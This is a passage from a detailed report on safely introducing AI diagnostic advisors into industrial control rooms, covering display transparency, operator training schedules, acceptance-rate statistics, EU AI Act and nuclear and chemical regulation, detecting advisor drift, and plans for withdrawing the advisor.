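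Research on uninhabited vehicles is more encouraging. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people used advice more accurately and decided faster when the display was more transparent. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants also got a message telling them to take their time and check carefully. This made no difference, so a "please verify" banner probably won't help much in a plant. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much information to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting, so a plant can settle on one layout and test it.

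Explanations in words need more care. Figliè and colleagues cite studies that link more elaborate explanations and harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. According to research summarised in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), conversation with an AI can help people judge its advice better than a fixed explanation does, but can also lead them to rely on the AI when it is wrong.

The advisor's screen should show the readings that differ between the likely causes, such as the valve position and supply-line pressure at the tank. It should also show the two most likely faults, with a probability for each. These probabilities must match how often the advisor is right. If it has shown "70%" beside 40 diagnoses, about 28 of them should have been right, although chance could put the count anywhere from 22 to 34. If only 18 were right, the builder should correct the figure or remove it.

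The main drawback is that the extra evidence takes up space on a screen that operators already find crowded. To check that it is worth the space, an instructor can blank the simulator's screens just after an operator accepts a diagnosis, as in the earlier trial, and ask what the valve position was. If most operators can't answer, the display isn't working as intended.

### Leave the action to the operator

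Manzey and colleagues favour an advisor that recommends actions but leaves operators to carry them out, as a compromise that keeps operators in practice at the controls. The drawback is a slower or less steady response. When the advisors' diagnoses were correct, oxygen stayed out of range for an average of 103 seconds with the advisor that acted by itself, compared with about 140 seconds with the two that left the actions to operators.

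This arrangement protects manual control but does little about wrong advice, so the plant still needs the other measures to protect diagnosis.

The protection is also easy to lose by accident. Operators may ask for an "accept all" button that enters every recommended setting at once, which is reasonable because typing in six numbers during an upset is tedious. But with the button, the advisor in effect carries out the actions, so managers should treat it as a rise in the degree of automation and test it as one. Even without the button, operators who start acting within seconds on advice that would take a minute to check may be copying numbers without thinking.

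### Practise without the advisor

Frank and Kluge compared three kinds of refresher, each about half an hour long, for students who had learned a week earlier to start up a simulated plant. One group practised the start-up four times with the manual. The second did it once, as a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The third did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in a procedure. The table shows the mistakes each group made in the final start-up, as a share of all possible mistakes.

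| Start-up procedure | No refresher | Written exercises | One test | Four practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 53% | 42% | 39% | 26% |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 67% | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Two sequences at once | 64% | 43% | 48% | 35% |

Practice came out best every time, and across the three experiments it was significantly better than the test. The test was no better than the written exercises. Frank and Kluge still conclude that a test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they describe it as taking the same half hour as the others. Practice may have done better partly because those students did four start-ups instead of one, but a plant could still use it if four runs fit into the same half hour.

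*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, concludes that any refresher is better than none. It also finds that mental and written refreshers preserve knowledge better than skill, but they are useful on a quiet night shift, when nobody can get to the simulator. People who taught a task to others retained more of it themselves, so veterans may also benefit from coaching newcomers.

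The review found that crews can lose coordination as well as individual skill, but it found no studies of refresher training for teams doing complex tasks of this kind. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) has since tested such training in the chemical industry, giving 45 people three short teamwork sessions on the job, with promising results. In a second study, 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after refreshing their emergency skills in virtual reality. Both studies are small, but they took place in the relevant industry.

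It is less clear how often operators need refreshers. Vogel and colleagues note that the chemical industry has no standard for refreshers like those in aviation and shipping. The students in the start-up experiments forgot a great deal within two weeks, but they were beginners. In the experiments covered by the 2022 review, the average gap between training and retesting was 17 weeks. A refresher every three months seems a sensible starting point for panel operators, and the plant can then adjust the interval based on its own test results.

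Plants can also hide the advisor during real work, but this is a poor way to practise diagnosis. In the earlier example, a plant has 50 upsets a year, and its operators handle 85% correctly alone and 95% with the advisor. Hiding the advisor in one upset out of ten would lead to about one extra mishandled upset every two years, and would give each of the plant's four crews about one upset a year to practise on. A simulator can provide several in an hour at no risk to the plant.

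Shifts without the advisor make more sense in steady running, because they get operators back into the habit of watching the trends. The advisor can keep running in the background, and the supervisor can bring it back if an upset begins. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the American nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) examine software that changes the degree of automation when workload rises or performance drops. They found that this generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation, though there is limited research on whether it helps when the automation fails. A fixed timetable is simpler to start with, because everyone knows in advance who is watching what.

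If operators' unaided scores keep falling, the refreshers are too rare or too easy. Good scores on familiar faults and poor scores on new ones suggest that operators are memorising the exercises.

### What acceptance rates hide

How often operators accept advice doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad, but plants will be tempted to judge training and design by it because the software logs it automatically. Suppose an advisor is right 97% of the time and an operator accepts 98% of its recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 970 are right and 30 are wrong, and the operator accepts 980 and rejects 20. Three very different operators could produce those figures.

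| Operator | Right advice accepted, out of 970 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 30 | Wrong advice caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only wrong advice | 970 | 10 | 67% |
| Rejects advice at random | 951 | 29 | 3% |
| Rejects only right advice | 950 | 30 | 0% |

The first is an excellent check on the advisor, and the third makes things worse with every rejection. Even the first must have accepted at least ten wrong recommendations, because at most 970 of the 980 accepted could have been right. A manager can't tell from the 98% acceptance rate which of the three is on shift. Figliè and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on an ideal acceptance rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports acceptance and rejection separately for right and wrong advice, and a plant should do the same.

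These figures are more useful alongside the diagnosis the operator made before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if someone already agreed with the advice, accepting it doesn't show whether they relied on it. Suppose that, of the ten wrong recommendations the first operator accepted, six matched her own diagnosis and four replaced a correct one. Only those four show over-reliance. The other six show that she doesn't know the fault well enough, which calls for a different kind of training.

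Real upsets are too rare to supply these numbers. With 50 diagnoses a year, an advisor that is 97% right makes one or two mistakes a year, so each of four crews sees a wrong diagnosis less than once every two years. The plant therefore has to insert wrong advice deliberately, and it should do so only in the simulator. A false diagnosis on the live plant could cause an accident, and once operators found out it was deliberate, they would have good reason to distrust everything else on the screen.

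Live logs can still show how long operators take to act on advice after seeing it, and which readings they open before acting. These measures are imperfect because operators can open a reading without taking it in, and the logs don't record when they look at readings that are always on screen. A steady fall in time spent or readings opened over several months is more informative than any single figure. Asking operators how much they trust the advisor is a poor substitute. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a study in which radiologists rated the same advice lower when it was labelled as AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

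### A one-year programme for one control room

Suppose a control room has 20 panel operators in four crews, a training simulator, and an advisor that is about to go live. The plant could combine these measures as follows.

| When | What each operator does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advisor goes live | Diagnoses 20 simulated faults without it | 4 |
| Month 1 | Sees the advisor give right advice, then a wrong diagnosis, then miss a fault, then stop working | 2 |
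| Months 4, 7 and 10 | Practises a start-up, then handles four faults without the advisor and six with it | 3 each time |
| Month 8 | Handles an upset with the whole crew, and the advisor fails halfway through | 2 |
| Month 12 | Diagnoses 20 new faults without the advisor | 4 |

In months 4, 7 and 10, the advisor handles four of six faults correctly, misdiagnoses one and misses one, in an order the operators don't know. From the first month, operators also give their own diagnosis before the live advisor shows its diagnosis, unless the upset is urgent.

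This comes to 21 hours per operator, or 420 in all. An instructor who takes operators one at a time, and crews together in month 8, needs 388 hours. Preparing the faults might take another 80, and reviewing the live logs for two hours a month adds 24. The total is 912 hours, roughly half of one person's working year. A plant should include the cost of these hours in the price of the advisor when deciding whether to buy it.

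The plant should decide in advance which results would make it change something.

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Five or more of the 20 operators follow the wrong diagnosis in one round | Repeat the month 1 session with new errors, and revise the evidence on the screen |
| Five or more notice the missed fault only when the ordinary alarm sounds | Add shifts without the advisor in steady running |
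| Operators reject more than 8 of the 80 right diagnoses in one round | Ask them why, and look for false warnings in the live logs |
| The average unaided score is 10 points below the baseline in a three-monthly round, or 6 points below it in month 12 | Practise unaided diagnosis every month |
| More than a third of first diagnoses are "don't know" | Shorten the list of causes, or ask only in training |

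These limits allow for chance variation. If operators follow one wrong diagnosis in ten on average, five or more of the 20 will do so in only about 4% of rounds. If they follow three in ten on average, about three-quarters of rounds will trigger the change. The 10-point limit is wider than the 6-point one because each quarterly round includes only 80 unaided faults, compared with 400 in month 12.

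One operator's results are too few to judge that person by, and using them for discipline would encourage people to share the answers. If a year passes without any of these results, the plant can drop one of the three refreshers, which saves 120 hours, and check whether the next year-end scores fall.

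## Approving, changing and withdrawing an advisor

Even with good test results and trained operators, a plant may have to satisfy AI law, a nuclear regulator, or the rules on changing a hazardous process before it can use an advisor. Which of these apply depends on what the software is for and where it runs. The approval then has to stay valid for years while the plant, the software and the staff change.

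### When European law treats an advisor as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. For an advisor, this depends on whether it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined that term in July 2026. Software is now a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for purposes such as user assistance or optimisation is exempt, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider, usually the vendor, determines the intended purpose, so a vendor that advertises its advisor as a way to prevent accidents will struggle to argue later that it is only a convenience.

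A safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a regulated product, such as a pressure vessel, that an outside body must certify. It can also be high-risk if it helps run critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret both rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under the draft, infrastructure software is high-risk only if it protects the infrastructure directly and its user is a company officially designated as a "critical entity". The same advisor could therefore be high-risk at one company but not another.

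A refinery's blending advisor is almost certainly not high-risk. Oil refining isn't on the infrastructure list, and finding the cheapest recipe within the specification is optimisation rather than a safety function. A bad recipe costs the refinery money but shouldn't hurt anyone. The answer could change if the refinery extended the software to warn of dangerous pressure. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives software that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown as an example of a safety function. Detecting a dangerous situation also counts as a safety function, so an advisor that only warned the operator could be high-risk if it were part of certified pressure equipment.

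Whether a gas-network advisor is high-risk depends on what it advises on. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page exempts software that predicts pipeline maintenance, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. Advice on saving compressor fuel would presumably be exempt too. But an advisor that recommends which valves to close when a main loses pressure is meant to prevent harm, and the nearest example, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, is high-risk.

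An advisor that ranks a power station's alarms and suggests causes is the hardest to classify, because it resembles one of the Commission's high-risk examples and two of its exempt ones. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. The Commission exempts software that detects such anomalies for an operator to check, and software that warns a control centre of a coming outage.

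The exemption for outage warnings depends partly on the warning being one precaution among several. A station that keeps its ordinary alarms and automatic trips can make the same argument, but removing alarms weakens its case. A station designated as a critical entity should plan for the high-risk duties if its advisor covers shutdowns or other hazardous upsets. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

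The duties for infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most advisors already in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives plants a reason to put off improvements. Companies must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use any advisor, including the blending one.

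### What the Act requires of vendors and plants

The most important rule for operators, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The article specifically mentions systems that give recommendations.

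Awareness is a weak safeguard, since 18 of the 42 people with an advisor in the Berlin experiment followed its wrong diagnosis despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. A vendor can't know, for example, that a plant has given one operator two units to watch.

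The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the plant's own duties. The plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. If the plant has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for judging an advisor, because a plant with 50 upsets a year would have records of only about 25. Keeping the logs for as long as the advisor is in service would be better.

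A plant can also take on the vendor's duties by accident. It legally becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, as the refinery might with its blending advisor. The original vendor must then share its technical documentation and the known ways the system fails, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Buyers should check for this restriction before they sign.

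### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators control who may operate a reactor as well as what equipment it has, so an advisor can't take the place of a qualified operator. In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or trainees under their supervision, may work the reactor controls. The rules also set a minimum number of licensed staff per shift and require operators to take an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. Canada's regulator certifies operators individually, while in Britain the company that holds the site licence appoints suitably qualified people.

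The NRC uses simulators for licence tests. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026) describes a draft update to the NRC's guide on these simulators. A plant that adds an advisor to the control room should also add it to the simulator, so that operators train for the job they will actually do.

US rules require control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art" human factors principles, so the NRC reviews how a design affects the people using it. Its own research gives applicants little reason to assume that more automation will help. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) compared software that acted only with the operator's consent with software that acted unless the operator objected. The more automated version sped up some responses, but in some scenarios it increased workload, particularly on simpler tasks.

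*A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) describes a practical way to prepare for such a review. For a major safety-related upgrade at an American nuclear plant, researchers mapped the decisions that licensed operators make during particular upsets, then used the map to set pass marks for the manual actions the upgrade would affect. A chemical plant could do the same before it installs an advisor.

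Rules written specifically for AI are still at an early stage. An NRC presentation refers to 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps where plants might use AI, on topics that include training and human factors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the existing guides on safety software were judged adequate for AI, though they may need additions. The NRC is also making digital upgrades easier. In November 2026 it proposed removing wording that plants had read as ruling out digital changes to reactor protection systems, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Since a September 2026 executive order, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website, which affects searches for its current position, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page.

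The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024, which *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* (Himmelstein, 2024) describes as high-level. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official says there are few agreed standards and calls existing safety and engineering principles a "perfect starting point". The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, issues safety standards that bind a plant only where national law adopts them. For now, a nuclear plant has to justify an advisor mainly under rules written for other equipment.

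### Chemical plants and the management of change

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires plants with processes that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals to follow a written procedure, called management of change, whenever they alter process chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. Before making the change, they must consider its technical basis and its effect on safety, update the operating procedures, and decide who has to authorise it. They must also train the operators whose work it affects before the changed process starts up. The EU's Seveso III Directive also requires major-hazard sites to have procedures for managing modifications.

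These rules were not written with AI advisors in mind, but software that never operates a valve can still change how a plant is run. OSHA requires written procedures to cover the steps for correcting a deviation from operating limits. If operators at the nitrogen tank used to work through the troubleshooting and now start from the advisor's diagnosis, the plant has changed how it corrects that deviation.

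Software updates are less clear, because the OSHA standard exempts a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification as the original. A vendor could claim that almost any update does. The plant can prevent this argument by including saved test cases in the specification. An update then counts as a replacement in kind only if the updated advisor gives the same advice as the original on all of them.

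Cutting staff because the advisor works well needs its own review. One operator may be able to run two units with the advisor on, but the plant will still have only one operator when the advisor is off.

### What makes an advisor go out of date

An advisor can become less accurate, even if its software has no faults, because the plant has changed since the advisor was built. Each kind of change leaves a different pattern in the data.

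| Change | How it shows | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New catalyst | From the restart on, reactor forecasts are wrong in the same direction, although the instruments agree with each other | Compare the simulator with the new data, then run the advisor in shadow mode |
| Changed feed | Errors come and go with particular deliveries, and some readings fall outside the range in the training data | Past cases with similar feed, and the count of false warnings |
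| Replaced instrument | One reading jumps on the day of the work, while related readings stay the same | Cases that depend on that reading, including a frozen sensor |
| Vendor update | The same saved inputs produce different advice | All saved cases, expert review of every changed answer, and operator trials if the screen or the recommended actions changed |

Waiting for wrong diagnoses is a slow way to detect that an advisor has become less accurate. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 85% at a plant with 50 upsets a year, expected errors rise from 2.5 to 7.5 a year, so confirming the decline could take months. Forecasts provide much more data. Suppose the advisor's temperature forecasts usually miss by about 0.4°C in either direction, and a new catalyst makes them 0.2°C too low on average. If the plant checks one forecast an hour and the errors are independent, the average of 64 errors has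 a standard error of 0.4 ÷ √64, or 0.05°C. The shift is four times that, so it would be clear in less than three days.

This method works only for advisors that make forecasts, and accurate forecasts don't guarantee good advice. It therefore doesn't replace reviewing the rules and stored interviews after each equipment change.

A vendor's update can raise an advisor's overall accuracy and still introduce new errors. Suppose a plant replays 300 saved cases, and the number of right answers rises from 270 to 276. The new version might have corrected 12 old errors and introduced 6 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Operators are also less likely to catch the six new errors, because they have learned where the old version was unreliable and have no reason to doubt the advisor elsewhere. They should see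 those cases before the update goes live, and the plant should reject the update if any of the new errors is dangerous.

None of this is possible if the vendor can change the software without telling anyone, which may happen when the advisor relies on a language model run by another company. The contract should let the plant stay on a tested version, require the vendor to give notice of every update, and guarantee that the plant can return to the previous version.

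### When operators' actions stop being evidence

A builder who trains or tests an advisor on operators' actions assumes that the operators made those decisions themselves, which is no longer true once they can see the advice.

Suppose operators would choose the same action as the advisor on their own in 60% of upsets. After the advisor goes live, they follow its advice automatically in 90% of upsets and decide for themselves in the rest. Measured agreement is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96%. A manager might report that the advisor now matches the experts almost perfectly, even though neither the advisor nor the operators have improved.

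Retraining on these records can also preserve outdated advice, such as slowing the fans in heavy rain after engineers have replaced the condenser on Mara's column. Suppose operators working alone would choose the right response 80% of the time, but they automatically follow the outdated advice in 75% of cases. The records would then contain the wrong action in 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 80% of cases, and a new version trained to copy the most common action would repeat the mistake. In this example, that happens whenever operators automatically follow more than 37.5% of the recommendations.

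Leaving out every action where the operator followed a recommendation removes most of the advisor's influence from the data, but it biases what remains towards unusual cases, mostly rejected advice and upsets the advisor missed. The diagnoses operators give before seeing the advice are a better source. Unaided simulator tests and the judgements of experts at sites without the advisor are also useful. Even operators' first diagnoses gradually become less independent, because people who have used an advisor for years learn to think of the causes it usually suggests.

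The plant should therefore keep an untouched copy of its records from before the advisor was installed. For every later upset, it should record the software version, the advice on the screen, when that advice appeared and what the operator did, because nobody can reconstruct these details afterwards.

### Who answers for a recommendation

The AI Act articles that give duties to vendors and plants don't specify which person is responsible for a particular decision. A plant should settle that in writing before the advisor goes live.

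| Decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Using the advisor at all, and how many operators work with it | Plant manager |
| Approving a version and the limits on its use | The engineer who signs the change |
| Accepting or rejecting a recommendation | Panel operator |
| Switching the advisor off during a shift | Shift supervisor |
| Software faults and limits the vendor failed to disclose | Vendor, as far as the law and the contract allow |

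To be fair to panel operators, the plant should judge them by what they could see and how much time they had, regardless of whether they accepted or rejected the advice. If a frozen sensor's reading matched a wrong diagnosis, the operator had little chance of catching the error. If the screen showed the valve wide open, the operator could have noticed. But the Berlin results suggest that some of a plant's own operators will miss such evidence too. When they do, better training and a better screen are likely to help more than discipline.

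A rule that operators must follow the advisor unless they can prove it wrong would make rejecting advice riskier for them than accepting it. Few operators could prove an error in the first minutes of an upset. A company that adopts this rule has in practice let the advisor decide, and should take responsibility for the results.

### Withdrawing the advisor

Every plant will have to run without its advisor at some point, either temporarily or permanently, and should decide in advance what conditions would require this.

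| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Advice that could take the plant past a safety limit, or signs of tampering | Switch the advisor off at once |
| A change to the plant or the software that nobody has tested | Switch off the affected functions until the tests are done |
| More wrong diagnoses than the plant's break-even rate allows | Withdraw it until the builder finds the cause and it passes the tests again |
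| The vendor plans to end support | Set a withdrawal date and start preparing the crews |
| Crews can't cope in drills without it | Add staff and training, and run the unit more cautiously in the meantime |

In the last case, switching the advisor off would leave the crews to do the job they have just failed at. The plant therefore depends on the advisor and can no longer safely withdraw it.

Minimum staffing should be the number of people who can handle the worst credible upset without the advisor. Suppose a plant went from three panel operators per shift to two after installing the advisor, and drills show that two are not enough. Restoring the third position on four crews takes four people, or about five with cover for holidays and illness. If a new operator needs 18 months to qualify, hiring can't fill those positions in time after a sudden withdrawal. The plant could keep some former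 operators qualified while they work elsewhere on the site. Otherwise it should agree in advance to cut production or shut the unit down when a third person isn't available.

Each crew should practise working without the advisor by handling five hard upsets in the simulator every year, at minimum staffing and with the advisor off. In at least one of them, a single network fault should disable both the advisor and some of the ordinary screens. With four crews, this gives 20 runs a year, which can reveal that a crew isn't ready but are too few to prove that all four are.

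Engineers should also rehearse switching the advisor off. If the advisor has been replacing a drifted pressure reading with its own estimate, switching it off sends the raw reading back to the controller, which may suddenly change the nitrogen flow. The plant needs a list of every value the advisor writes and every alarm that engineers removed or relaxed because of it. Unless the advice is dangerous, the crew should restore those alarms and put the affected controllers on manual before switching the advisor off.
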